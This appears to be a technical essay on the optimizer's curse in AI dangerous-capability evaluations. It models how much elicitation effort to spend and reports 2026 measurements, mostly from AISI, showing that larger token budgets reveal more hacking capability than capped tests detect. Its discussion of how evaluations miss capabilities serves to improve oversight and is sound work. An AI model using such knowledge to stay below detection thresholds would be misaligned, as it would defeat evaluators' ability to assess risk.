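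Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had run twice, on separate samples. They applied each method to the first run and compared its estimate with the result of the second. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 with no correction, 1.121 with global shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage, so the two methods cut the error by 12% and 21%. The second runs were noisy too, and correcting the first run can't remove that noise, so the improvement against the true effects was probably larger.

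The curse may not have been severe in these experiments. An earlier version of the study, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the uncorrected 90% intervals had 92% coverage. Heavy selection bias would probably have lowered coverage to well below 90%.

All this is good evidence that shrinkage improves estimates when there are many comparable past cases and the noise is measurable, but weaker evidence for using hybrid shrinkage with a crude loss model. Leaving very large estimates alone makes sense if they usually reflect very large effects, as some do at Meta. But if an evaluator's largest estimates usually come from the least reliable guesses about L, those estimates need shrinking most.

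### Accuracy and choice need different methods

A better estimate does not always lead to a better choice. Berman and colleagues compared shrinkage with the main alternatives in a simulation that they matched to data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform. Each experiment had 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions, and each version had an 82% chance of making no difference at all. As in their other simulations, the best method depended on what the company wanted:

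| Aim | Method they recommend |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the winner's value that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| An estimate with the smallest squared error | Bayesian shrinkage |
| An interval that contains the true value with the stated frequency | Empirical likelihood, a way of building intervals without assuming a bell curve |
| Choosing the best version | No correction |

Shrinkage does well on squared error because it accepts some bias in exchange for less random variation. On that measure it came first when there were few versions, and a bootstrap correction overtook it as their number grew. (A bootstrap resamples the data many times, measures how much picking a winner inflates the result in each resample, and subtracts the average.)

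Shrinkage may still help people make the right choice, despite the result in the last row. Berman and colleagues gave every version the same number of visitors, so the noise was nearly equal across versions, and with equal noise shrinkage picks the same winner as the plug-in rule. Their design left out the case where shrinkage could have reduced regret, in which one option's estimates are much noisier than another's. The Meta study doesn't fill this gap because it measured the accuracy of the estimates, not whether they would have led to better launches.

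Cross-fitting and the bootstrap need no prior, so an evaluator who lacks one can still use them on data that can be split or resampled, such as test scores. Neither method works on a single expert's guess about L.

### What a wrong prior mean costs

The formula is equivalent to (1 − B)m + BV, so if the evaluator's prior mean m is too high by d, the posterior mean is too high by (1 − B)d. The posterior mean keeps half of the error when B is 0.5 and 80% of it when B is 0.2.

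An uncorrected estimate V is also biased, and is too high by (1 − B)(V − m) on average, where m is the true prior mean. The bias from shrinking toward a wrong mean has the same factor (1 − B), so it is smaller than the bias from not shrinking as long as the wrong mean is closer to m than the winning estimate is.

That condition is fairly easy to meet, so a rough prior is often good enough to reduce overstatement. In the example with three plans, the winning estimate averages 1.20, so the evaluator could misplace the prior mean by up to 1.2 standard deviations in either direction and still have less average bias than with the plug-in rule.

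Choosing between plans is more sensitive to the prior mean when their noise differs. Any error in the prior mean carries over into the shrunk estimates, at 80% of its size for the new fine-tuning method but only 14% for the familiar tools. If the prior mean should have been 5 instead of 0, a mistake of one prior standard deviation, the shrunk estimates become 6.0 for the fine-tuning method and 5.9 for the tools, so the fine-tuning method now ranks above the tools. The choice then depends on the evaluator's view of what such plans are usually worth, and a reasonable colleague might disagree.

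### The dispute over precise priors

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by Christian Smith on the website Coverage Critic, argues that the Bayesian correction is usually unworkable in the situations where people most need it. Smith spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and led work on its main cost-effectiveness estimates for most of that time. He grants that the correction may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those options turned out. Most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are so new that nobody could have collected one.

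Christian Smith calls the Bayesian correction a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for trying to solve a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't usually have, in this case a well-founded prior. A common substitute is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Assuming equal odds works for someone who knows that a friend is in a coffee shop one block away but not in which direction. It works badly for someone who plans to hand out a vitamin at three times the dose researchers have studied and assumes the benefit is as likely to rise faster than the dose as more slowly.

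GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky has proposed using intuition as the prior instead. He thinks people can rarely make the adjustment sensibly with an explicit formula. Christian Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation. Smith suspects that Karnofsky means ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more like a general method than it is.

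Both criticisms reflect a general doubt about precise probabilities. Smith asks how likely someone is to develop whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, in his lifetime. He says 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He calls such numbers "hazy probabilities". Anyone can put them into a decision model as easily as the odds of a coin toss, although another person's equally sincere answer might differ by a factor of a hundred. An evaluator's figure for L is surely hazy in this sense, and p often is too.

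Readers debated the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[Link] The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Defenders of the Bayesian view replied that everybody has a prior, whether or not they write it down, and that someone who finds several priors reasonable can combine them into one. They can also express haziness by how far a probability would move in response to new evidence. Two people may both give a 50% chance of heads, one for a coin tossed a thousand times and the other for a coin never tossed, but a run of heads should move only the second estimate much.

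Another reply was that the correction usually doesn't change the ranking and matters only when comparing well-understood options with poorly understood ones. Smith answered that estimates for poorly understood options differ in reliability, and that people don't fully know how reliable each one is. In the formula, this means σ varies from option to option and nobody fully knows by how much. That seems true of elicitation plans, and this is when the ranking is most likely to be wrong. One participant in the forum discussion cited Denrell and Liu (2012), who found that when reliability varies enough between options, the option with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice.

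Christian Smith suggests looking at a problem through several models, favouring options that do well under most of them, and testing models on decisions that give quick feedback, but he offers no formula. A critic on the forum pointed out that choosing the option that the most models favour still means picking a winner, so the same curse can arise in another form. Smith later agreed that informal methods don't eliminate the curse.

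Smith and Winkler prove that the corrected estimate of the winner is right on average, but their proof assumes that the prior is correct. A coin example in the forum discussion, which gets closest to the real disagreement, shows what can happen when it isn't. Suppose someone wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads out of nine. They know that one of the coins lands heads 70% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the chooser doesn't know this, treats every possible bias as equally likely, and tosses each of them twice. Under that prior, a coin that lands heads both times has a posterior mean of 75%, which beats 70%. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight fair coins does this, so the chooser picks the best coin only 10% of the time, slightly less often than by picking at random.

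A defender objected that the example relies on information the chooser lacks, and that anyone who expects most coins to be fair should use a prior that reflects this. Both points are correct, and the problem is the prior rather than Bayes' rule, but a chooser with the wrong prior still ends up with the wrong coin. With hundreds of coins, a hierarchical model would fix the problem, because about a quarter of them would land heads twice instead of the third that the flat prior predicts. With eight coins, the expected numbers are 2 and 2.7, which are too close to tell apart. An evaluator with a handful of past decisions would have much the same difficulty checking a prior.

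One participant suggested checking how much the answer depends on the prior, and preferring options that do well under most reasonable priors. A defender of the Bayesian view warned that too much of this overcorrects, by favouring options that are reliable but not worth much. Still, an evaluator can run the check without settling what probabilities are. If every prior that someone on the team would defend leads to the same plan, the team doesn't need a precise one. If prior means of 0 and 5 lead to different plans, as they do for the fine-tuning method and the tools, the team can average the priors, but it must also choose the weights by judgement, without data.

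## A worked model: optimizing effort against fixed margins

Priors matter to an evaluator only if they change how many weeks to spend or how much loss to expect. The small model below illustrates how large those changes can be. Nobody has fitted it to a real evaluation, and most of its inputs are assumptions. It keeps the formula J(e) = ce + A·m(e), gives the miss probability a simple form, and compares four rules for setting effort: the plug-in rule, an effort margin, fixed effort and full Bayesian shrinkage. It leaves out score margins because each test has only two possible results, capability shown or not shown.

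### How the chance of a miss falls with effort

Suppose an AI system has the capability, and every week of elicitation has the same chance of revealing it if earlier weeks have failed. The miss probability then falls exponentially:

m(e) = exp(−ke)

Here k is the rate at which effort uncovers a capability. If k is 0.25 a week, the evaluator has a 22% chance of finding the capability in any given week, and still misses it 37% of the time after four weeks and 8% after ten.

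Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han derived a curve of this kind in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, and each test targets one level. A test aimed above a system's true level always fails. The evaluator estimates the system's level as the highest any test has shown, so the evaluator misses that the system has crossed the danger threshold when every test between the threshold and the true level fails.

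That probability can be found by cutting this stretch of the scale into many thin slices of width d. If the tests in a slice have sensitivity r, they succeed with probability rd and fail with probability 1 − rd. Multiplying the failure probabilities for all the slices gives exp(−R), where R is the sensitivity added up over the whole stretch. In one of the paper's examples, tests with a low but steady sensitivity have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If sensitivity drops sharply a little above the threshold, because nobody had the resources to build tests for the higher levels, the chance rises to 40%.

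Bova and colleagues suggest treating test-building as linear, so that each additional unit of resources adds the same amount of sensitivity. R is then proportional to effort, so exp(−R) becomes exp(−ke).

When a system has only just crossed the threshold, tests can succeed only over a short stretch, so its k is small and evaluators will easily miss it. The derivation also assumes there are no false positives. Bova and colleagues concede that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, uses the same curve. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called it fairly realistic in many military applications but a poor fit in others.

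### The best number of weeks

With this curve, the condition for the best effort, c = −A·m′(e), becomes c = kA·exp(−ke). Taking logarithms gives

e* = (1/k) ln(kA/c)

At that effort, the remaining expected loss is c/k, whatever A is. The lowest total is therefore J* = ce* + c/k.

For L, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) offers a round number. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which an AI model materially contributes to more than $1 billion of damage. (That is a legal cut-off, not a forecast of how bad an incident would be.) Suppose L is $1 billion, p is 2%, a week of elicitation costs $0.1 million including computing, and k is 0.25 a week. Then:

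- A is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million
- kA/c is 50, and its logarithm is 3.91
- the best effort is 3.91/0.25, or 15.6 weeks
- testing costs $1.56 million and leaves a 2% chance of missing the capability, which is worth $0.40 million
- the total expected loss is $1.96 million

Because of the logarithm, effort responds slowly to the stakes. Doubling L adds 2.8 weeks, and multiplying it by ten adds 9.2.

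*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) contains the same equation. It was written after a 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Van Dantzig assumed that the cost of raising a dike grows in proportion to the added height, and that the yearly chance of the sea rising above the dike falls exponentially with that height. The best height then depends on the logarithm of the value of what the dike protects. He could estimate his equivalent of k from decades of tide records.

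### What an error in A costs

Suppose the evaluator knows c and k but has only an estimate of A, written Â. Let u be the logarithm of Â/A, so that u is zero when the estimate is right, positive when it is too high and negative when it is too low. The plug-in rule chooses e* + u/k weeks. Compared with the best choice, this adds (c/k)u to the cost of testing and changes the remaining loss from c/k to (c/k)exp(−u). Adding the two changes gives the regret for a single decision:

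regret = (c/k)(u + exp(−u) − 1)

With the numbers above, c/k is $0.4 million. The table shows what happens when the evaluator misjudges A by a factor of ten.

| Estimate of A | Weeks chosen | Cost of testing | True loss remaining | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (ten times too low) | 6.4 | $0.64m | $4.00m | $4.64m | $2.68m |
| $20 million (correct) | 15.6 | $1.56m | $0.40m | $1.96m | none |
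| $200 million (ten times too high) | 24.9 | $2.49m | $0.04m | $2.53m | $0.56m |

Both errors move the effort by 9.2 weeks, but the low estimate costs almost five times as much as the high one. An evaluator who tests for too long spends an extra $0.1 million a week and recovers a little of it through a lower miss probability. Cutting the test short saves the same $0.1 million a week, but the expected loss grows exponentially with the number of weeks cut.

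Statisticians call a penalty with this shape a LINEX loss, because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) gives the general formula, which goes back to Varian (1975). The regret above is the version that penalizes underestimates more. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) illustrates the asymmetry with a forecast of how high a river will rise. If the forecast is too high, people may evacuate for nothing, but if it is too low, they may lose their property or their lives. A forecaster who takes this into account will predict a somewhat higher crest than seems most likely.

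Underestimates are also harder to notice. An evaluator who puts A at $2 million tests for about six weeks, and a test that short would miss a real capability 20% of the time. A clean result then seems to confirm that the AI system was harmless. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* warns against counting a scenario as verified safe when it has had few trials and shown no failures, because the testers have barely examined it.

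### The plug-in rule on average

To find the average loss from these errors, suppose that u is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The estimate Â then has a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that people misjudge by factors rather than by fixed amounts. If s is 1, 95% of estimates lie within a factor of seven of their median.

When u follows a bell curve, the average of exp(u) is exp(mean of u + s²/2). The estimate is unbiased only if that average is 1, so u must average −s²/2. An unbiased estimate is therefore too low more often than too high. If s is 1, it is too low 69% of the time, and occasional large overestimates bring the average up to the true value.

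The same rule gives the average of exp(−u), which is exp(s²/2 + s²/2), or exp(s²). The optimizer's curse in this model then takes three lines:

average estimated loss = J* − (c/k)s²/2

average true loss = J* + (c/k)(exp(s²) − 1 − s²/2)

average overstatement = (c/k)(exp(s²) − 1)

The first line holds because the evaluator always expects a remaining loss of c/k, so their estimate differs from J* only in the cost of testing, which changes by (c/k)u. The second line is the regret formula averaged over u. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third.

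When s is 1, the plug-in rule tests for 13.6 weeks on average, two fewer than it should. The estimated loss averages $1.76 million and the true loss averages $2.45 million, so the estimate understates the loss by $0.69 million, of which $0.49 million is regret.

More than two thirds of the overstatement here is regret, whereas none of it was with three equally good elicitation plans. A better rule could recover part of the money lost to regret.

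### An effort margin as the Bayesian answer

A Bayesian evaluator needs a prior for A. Suppose for now the prior is flat in log A, so that A is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Given an estimate Â, log A then follows a bell curve with centre ln  + s²/2 and standard deviation s. The mean of A is the exponential of that centre times exp(s²/2), which equals Â·exp(s²).

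Because J is linear in A, only this mean matters for the decision. Putting it into the formula for the best effort gives

effort = plug-in effort + s²/k

If s and k are the same for every AI system, the second term is a constant. The Bayesian correction is then exactly an effort margin. With s at 1 and k at 0.25, the margin is four weeks. (The general LINEX solution in *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020), which that paper credits to Zellner (1986), gives the same answer.)

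| Rule | Average weeks | Cost of testing | True loss remaining | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 13.6 | $1.36m | $1.09m | $2.45m | $1.76m |
| Plug-in plus four weeks | 17.6 | $1.76m | $0.40m | $2.16m | $2.16m |
| Perfect knowledge of A | 15.6 | $1.56m | $0.40m | $1.96m | $1.96m |

The margin costs $0.40 million and averts $0.69 million of expected loss. It also removes the overstatement, since the estimated and true totals now match. The remaining regret of $0.20 million comes from not knowing A, and no rule that relies on the estimate alone can remove it on average under this prior.

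So optimizing and using a fixed margin are partly compatible. An evaluator who knows roughly how noisy the estimates are can derive the margin from the formula, and may as well put that margin in a written policy.

However, the size of the margin depends a good deal on what the forecaster's number means. Two of the four weeks only offset the tendency of an unbiased log-normal estimate to come out low, and the other two guard against the higher cost of testing too little. If the forecaster is instead as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the median estimate is correct and the first adjustment is unnecessary. The margin is then s²/(2k), or two weeks, and saves only about $0.06 million compared with the plug-in rule.

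The forecaster may also have reported a probability-weighted average of all the outcomes, from a harmless failure to a disaster. If the probabilities are sound, the estimate is already a Bayesian mean, so the right margin is zero and adding four weeks counts the same uncertainty twice. Someone who asks an expert for "a figure for L" should therefore find out whether the answer is a median or a mean, because confusing them can shift the effort by two weeks at s = 1.

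Some policies state a safety margin as a multiple of the harm. This has the same effect, because multiplying A by a factor f adds ln(f)/k weeks whatever A is. A factor of 2.7 adds the same four weeks. Van Dantzig multiplied the value of the property behind the dikes to allow for human lives and the disorder a flood would cause. He thought the responsible authorities would have to choose the factor "more or less arbitrarily", and used two in one calculation.

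Better information should reduce the margin. If four forecasters made independent errors of the same size, the average of the logarithms of their forecasts would have a quarter of the variance, and the margin would fall from four weeks to one. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) likewise finds that when companies use an experiment's result to set their operations, the best adjustment to the plug-in estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size. Forecasters of L probably share many of their errors, so asking a fourth one will help less than it would if their errors were independent.

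### When AI systems differ in how dangerous they are

The flat prior assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about how A varies from one AI system to the next. Suppose instead that log A follows a bell curve across systems, with standard deviation t and a centre the evaluator knows. Fixed effort then becomes a serious alternative, because the evaluator can choose one level that suits the whole population and ignore the individual estimates.

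Full Bayesian shrinkage combines the two sources of information. It sets effort at a weighted average:

effort = B × (plug-in effort + s²/(2k)) + (1 − B) × (best fixed effort)

The weight B is t²/(s² + t²), as in the general shrinkage formula. When s and t are both 1 and the median A is $20 million, B is one half and the best fixed effort is 17.6 weeks, two more than the median system needs. If the plug-in rule gives 10 weeks for a system, the Bayesian rule gives 14.8, which is halfway between 12 (two more than the plug-in figure) and 17.6. If the plug-in rule gives 24, the Bayesian rule gives 21.8.

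For three of the rules, average regret is v/2 in units of c/k, where v is the variance of the remaining uncertainty about log A. When an evaluator allows correctly for that uncertainty, the error u averages v/2 and exp(−u) averages exactly 1, so u + exp(−u) − 1 averages v/2. The variance v is t² for fixed effort, which uses only the prior; s² for the effort margin, which uses only the estimate; and s²t²/(s² + t²) for full Bayes, which uses both. The table gives regret in the same units, so each 0.1 is worth $40,000 per AI system tested.

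| Rule | Average regret | s = 0.5, t = 1 | s = 1, t = 1 | s = 1, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | s²t²/(2(s² + t²)) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Effort margin | s²/2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed effort | t²/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Plug-in | exp(s²) − 1 − s²/2 | 0.16 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

(These formulas let the recommended effort go below zero, which is impossible in practice. With a median A of $20 million, this inflates the plug-in figure in the middle case by about 3%.)

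Full Bayes has the lowest regret in every column because the table assumes that the evaluator has the right prior and knows s. The other three rules rank differently across the columns. When the estimates are good and AI systems differ a lot, as in the first case, even the uncorrected plug-in rule has less than a third of the regret of fixed effort, which spends too much time on harmless systems and too little on dangerous ones. *Knowing When to Stop* makes a related argument for stopping early on well-understood combinations of model and task, since the saved effort can go to cases at the edge of a model's abilities. When the estimates are noisy and the systems are much alike, as in the last case, fixed effort comes close to full Bayes, and the plug-in rule has about ten times the regret of fixed effort.

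An effort margin beats fixed effort whenever the estimation error (s) is smaller than the real differences between systems (t). The plug-in rule beats fixed effort only when s is smaller still. If t is 1, s must be below about 0.76, which means that 95% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4.5 of their median.

Forecasts of A are unlikely to be anywhere near that good. If one standard deviation of error is a factor of ten, then s is 2.3. With t still at 1, B falls to 0.16, and the Bayesian rule barely responds to the estimates. Its recommendations have a standard deviation of 1.6 weeks, while the number of weeks that AI systems truly need has a standard deviation of four. Its regret is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for fixed effort. That difference is about $30,000 per system, which might not cover the cost of producing the forecasts. As s grows further, B goes to zero and the Bayesian rule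 turns into fixed effort.

This is the model's strongest case for fixed effort. The estimates carry too little information to be worth acting on, so the Bayesian rule approaches a fixed level, and this result does not depend on caution. The effort margin does badly because it uses the estimate without discounting it and then adds s²/k, or about 21 weeks, to compensate.

The result depends on t, however. If the real differences between AI systems are also around a factor of ten, fixed effort has twice the regret of full Bayes, or roughly half a million dollars more per system. A developer that tests small updates to one product line probably faces a small t. An institute that tests everything from a phone assistant to the newest frontier model faces a large one, though even roughly sorting the systems into two or three risk classes would reduce the variation within each class.

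### If the prior is wrong

Fixed effort and full Bayes both rely on knowing the centre of the prior. Suppose s and t are both 1, but the evaluator puts the median A at $2 million when it is really $20 million. An evaluator could easily make this mistake by basing a policy on records of older, weaker AI systems and never revising it. The next table gives the regrets for this error and the opposite one, again in units of c/k.

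| Rule | Prior correct | Prior ten times too low | Prior ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Effort margin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed effort | 0.50 | 7.20 | 1.90 |
| Plug-in | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Fixed effort falls from 17.6 weeks to 8.4, and every system gets the same inadequate test. The regret of 7.2 equals $2.9 million per system, more than the total expected loss under any rule when the prior is correct. Full Bayes gives the prior half the weight, so its effort falls by only 4.6 weeks, but this still makes it slightly worse than the plug-in rule. The effort margin doesn't use the prior, so its regret stays the same.

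An effort margin is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody trusts the prior. In this example, it does better than full Bayes once the prior is more than about 3.5 times too low or five times too high. Anyone who has to set a fixed effort also has a reason to set it high, since the table shows that a prior ten times too low leads to almost four times as much loss as one ten times too high.

The effort margin can do harm if the evaluator has the wrong value for s. Suppose the evaluator assumes s is 1 and adds four weeks, but the estimates are better than that and s is 0.5. The right margin is then one week, and adding four gives a regret of 0.35, more than twice the 0.16 that the plug-in rule would have incurred without any margin. If s is instead 1.5, the right margin is nine weeks, and adding only four roughly doubles the regret.

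### Noise and wrong form

All these results assume that the formula is right and only the figure for A is uncertain. Averaging more independent estimates reduces the noise in A, and if the size of the noise is known, shrinkage or a margin can correct for it. Neither method fixes a mistake in the formula itself. If the miss probability doesn't fall the way exp(−ke) does, the evaluator could know A perfectly and still get the expected loss badly wrong.

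An error in k lies somewhere in between, because k is an input but also determines how fast the whole curve falls. Suppose the evaluator knows that A is $20 million but believes k is 0.5 when it is 0.25. The plug-in rule then gives 9.2 weeks of testing, with an estimated loss of $1.12 million. The true loss is $2.92 million, because the test misses the capability 10% of the time instead of the expected 1%. The regret is $0.96 million, so overestimating the speed of elicitation by a factor of two does as much damage as underestimating the harm, A, by a factor of five.

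Now suppose that the evaluator has the average k right but k varies from one capability to another. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the effect of similar variation when language models make repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and getting around safety training. The paper measures failure by the negative logarithm of the success rate, which falls exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem. The average over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain.

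The same thing would happen with elicitation. If k averages 0.25 but follows an exponential distribution, in which most capabilities are harder to find than average and a few are much easier, the miss probability becomes 1/(1 + 0.25e). After 15.6 weeks it is 20%, not 2%. Even with no noise in A, the expected loss is $5.64 million, nearly three times the $1.96 million the evaluator had calculated.

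The best effort under the correct curve is 24.3 weeks, with a loss of $5.26 million. An evaluator who happened to add a four-week margin would recover about three quarters of the $0.38 million of regret. An effort margin can therefore help with this kind of error, but nobody could have derived its size from s. Even the best effort leaves a loss far above the original estimate, because most of the overstatement comes from capabilities that are slow to find under any schedule.

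Some capabilities may not respond to known methods at all. Suppose that 5% of them escape every technique the evaluators have, although an outsider will find a way to use them after release. The miss probability then has a floor:

m(e) = 0.05 + 0.95·exp(−ke)

However long the test runs, 5% of A remains, which is $1 million. An evaluator who doesn't know about this floor tests for 15.6 weeks and expects to lose $1.96 million, but the true expected loss is $2.94 million. Knowing about the floor would only reduce the best effort to 15.4 weeks, because extra weeks can only help with the other 95%. The regret from testing for 15.6 weeks is therefore about $500, even though the evaluator underestimates the loss by $0.98 million.

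Shrinkage doesn't fix this, because it adjusts the estimate of A and the mistake is in m(e). An effort margin only adds weeks of testing with methods that don't work on the capabilities in question. The evaluator can include a possible floor in the formula, but has to think of it first and give it a probability.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general way of doing so for any risk that an argument makes out to be tiny. The argument supplies the probability of an event X if its reasoning is sound, and the reasoning may be flawed:

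P(X) = P(X | sound)·P(sound) + P(X | flawed)·P(flawed)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

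The exponential formula produces tiny probabilities of this kind whenever effort is large. After 40 weeks, it puts the chance of a miss at about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 20 with the 5% floor. An evaluator who presents the first figure as the result of a long and careful test is giving the chance of a miss on the assumption that the exponential curve still holds at such low probabilities.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as well make a risk look too high when the probability is ordinary, but not when it is extremely small, since almost any alternative is larger. Likewise, an error in A can go either way, and an evaluator should not assume that the harm is greater than estimated just because the estimate is poor. But a miss probability of 1 in 22,000 can be too high by at most 1 in 22,000, while it can be too low by much more.

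They also observe that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are flawed. For elicitation, that would mean a second team using different techniques. If the second team could find half of the capabilities the first misses, it would avert $0.5 million of expected loss, so it would be worth hiring for any amount less than that. Spending $0.5 million on five more weeks of the original methods would avert less than $0.3 million.

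## Measurements of AI systems: how uncertain the inputs are

Several experiments published in 2026 measure how much more AI models can do with extra computing. The results help somewhat in estimating one input of the worked model, the rate at which effort uncovers a capability. To estimate the expected loss, evaluators have little except expert opinion, and individual experts' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

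### How much more effort finds

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much an outsider could improve a finished model, partly to inform the safety margin in its own test protocol. It ran agents (language models connected to a program that lets them take actions) on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server or answering research questions. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, the further training given after a model has learned to predict text, had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR raised it to 38% by adding better tools, revised prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, but this gain was not statistically significant.

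METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-trained model much more capable, though it expected that considerable improvement was still possible. The agents' performance levelled off within their budget of 500,000 tokens per task. Recent models keep improving at budgets up to 200 times as large.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports what happened when AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with larger token budgets. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Success rates rose roughly log-linearly with the budget, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

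McFadyen and colleagues describe how AISI collected its hacking data. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each made five attempts at 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The testers told a model when it had succeeded but gave no hints about partial progress. They deliberately used simple techniques, so the results are a lower bound on what these models can do.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through and an industrial control system that takes seven. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps.

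Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, has since completed both attacks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model has finished the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the test at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the capability was absent.

AISI also looked beyond hacking, and the gains there varied a lot:

| Benchmark | Change in token budget | Result |
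|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% better |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million | About 22% better |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. Tests that limit tokens may therefore understate a model's hacking ability more than its biology ability, since it can't run biology experiments itself. However, AISI's experiments didn't include dangerous biology.

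*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), an independent test, ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving with more tokens, but eventually each doubling helped less than the one before. Assuming log-linear growth may therefore overestimate performance on very long runs.

### What log-linear returns do to the best level of effort

The worked model assumed that the miss probability falls exponentially with effort. Each doubling of effort then squares the miss probability, so 30% becomes 9% and then 0.8%. With log-linear returns, each doubling only lowers the miss probability by the same number of percentage points.

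AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate would rise by an average of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. The next table extends this trend past 50 million tokens and compares it with an exponential curve that also passes through 30% at 50 million.

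| Token budget | Still unsolved, log-linear | Still unsolved, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 70% | 70% |
| 100 million | 65% | 49% |
| 200 million | 59% | 24% |
| 400 million | 54% | 6% |

If the model could solve every task given enough tokens, these shares are the probabilities that a test misses a capability the model has. An evaluator relying on the exponential curve would expect a test with 400 million tokens to miss 6% of the model's capabilities, but it would miss more than half.

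AISI compared 289 hacking and software tasks and found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Each larger budget therefore brings another group of longer tasks within reach. This is why the two curves can both be right: the average across tasks can rise slowly even if the chance of missing any one capability falls fast. A similar effect appeared in the worked model when the rate k varied between capabilities.

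The change of curve also affects how much testing is worthwhile. Let n be the token budget, c the cost of one more token across the whole test, and b the drop in miss probability from each doubling. At budget n, one more token reduces the miss probability by b/(n ln 2). Setting its cost equal to the expected loss it averts gives

n* = Ab/(c ln 2)

Here the best effort is proportional to A, the expected loss with no test, whereas under the exponential curve it grew with the logarithm of A. An evaluator who overestimates A by a factor of ten will therefore use ten times as many tokens as they should. In the worked model, the same mistake added about nine weeks to a test that should have taken 16.

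With u again standing for the logarithm of the estimated A divided by the true A, the regret is

regret = (Ab/ln 2)(exp(u) − 1 − u)

This is the worked model's formula with the sign of u reversed and a different constant in front. A tenfold overestimate now causes almost five times as much loss as a tenfold underestimate, so the argument that testing too little is the worse mistake no longer holds.

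The effort margin is also less attractive here. If the estimate of A is unbiased, the plug-in budget is right on average, and multiplying the estimated harm by a safety factor only increases the average regret. Adding a fixed number of tokens can still help, because it protects against very low estimates with little downside. Under the exponential curve, one margin suited every AI system, but here the best margin is proportional to A (about two fifths of the right budget when the error s is 1), so the evaluator can't set it without knowing A.

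At present, these uncertainties should not stop an evaluator from buying more tokens. AISI's attempts, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, and doubling the token budget would add roughly the same amount. Models solved 8% of tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, a gain of 3.4 percentage points per doubling. If the miss probability falls at that rate, another doubling is worth the money whenever A is more than about $100,000. A is $20 million in the worked model, and another doubling would still be worthwhile if that figure were almost 200 times too high.

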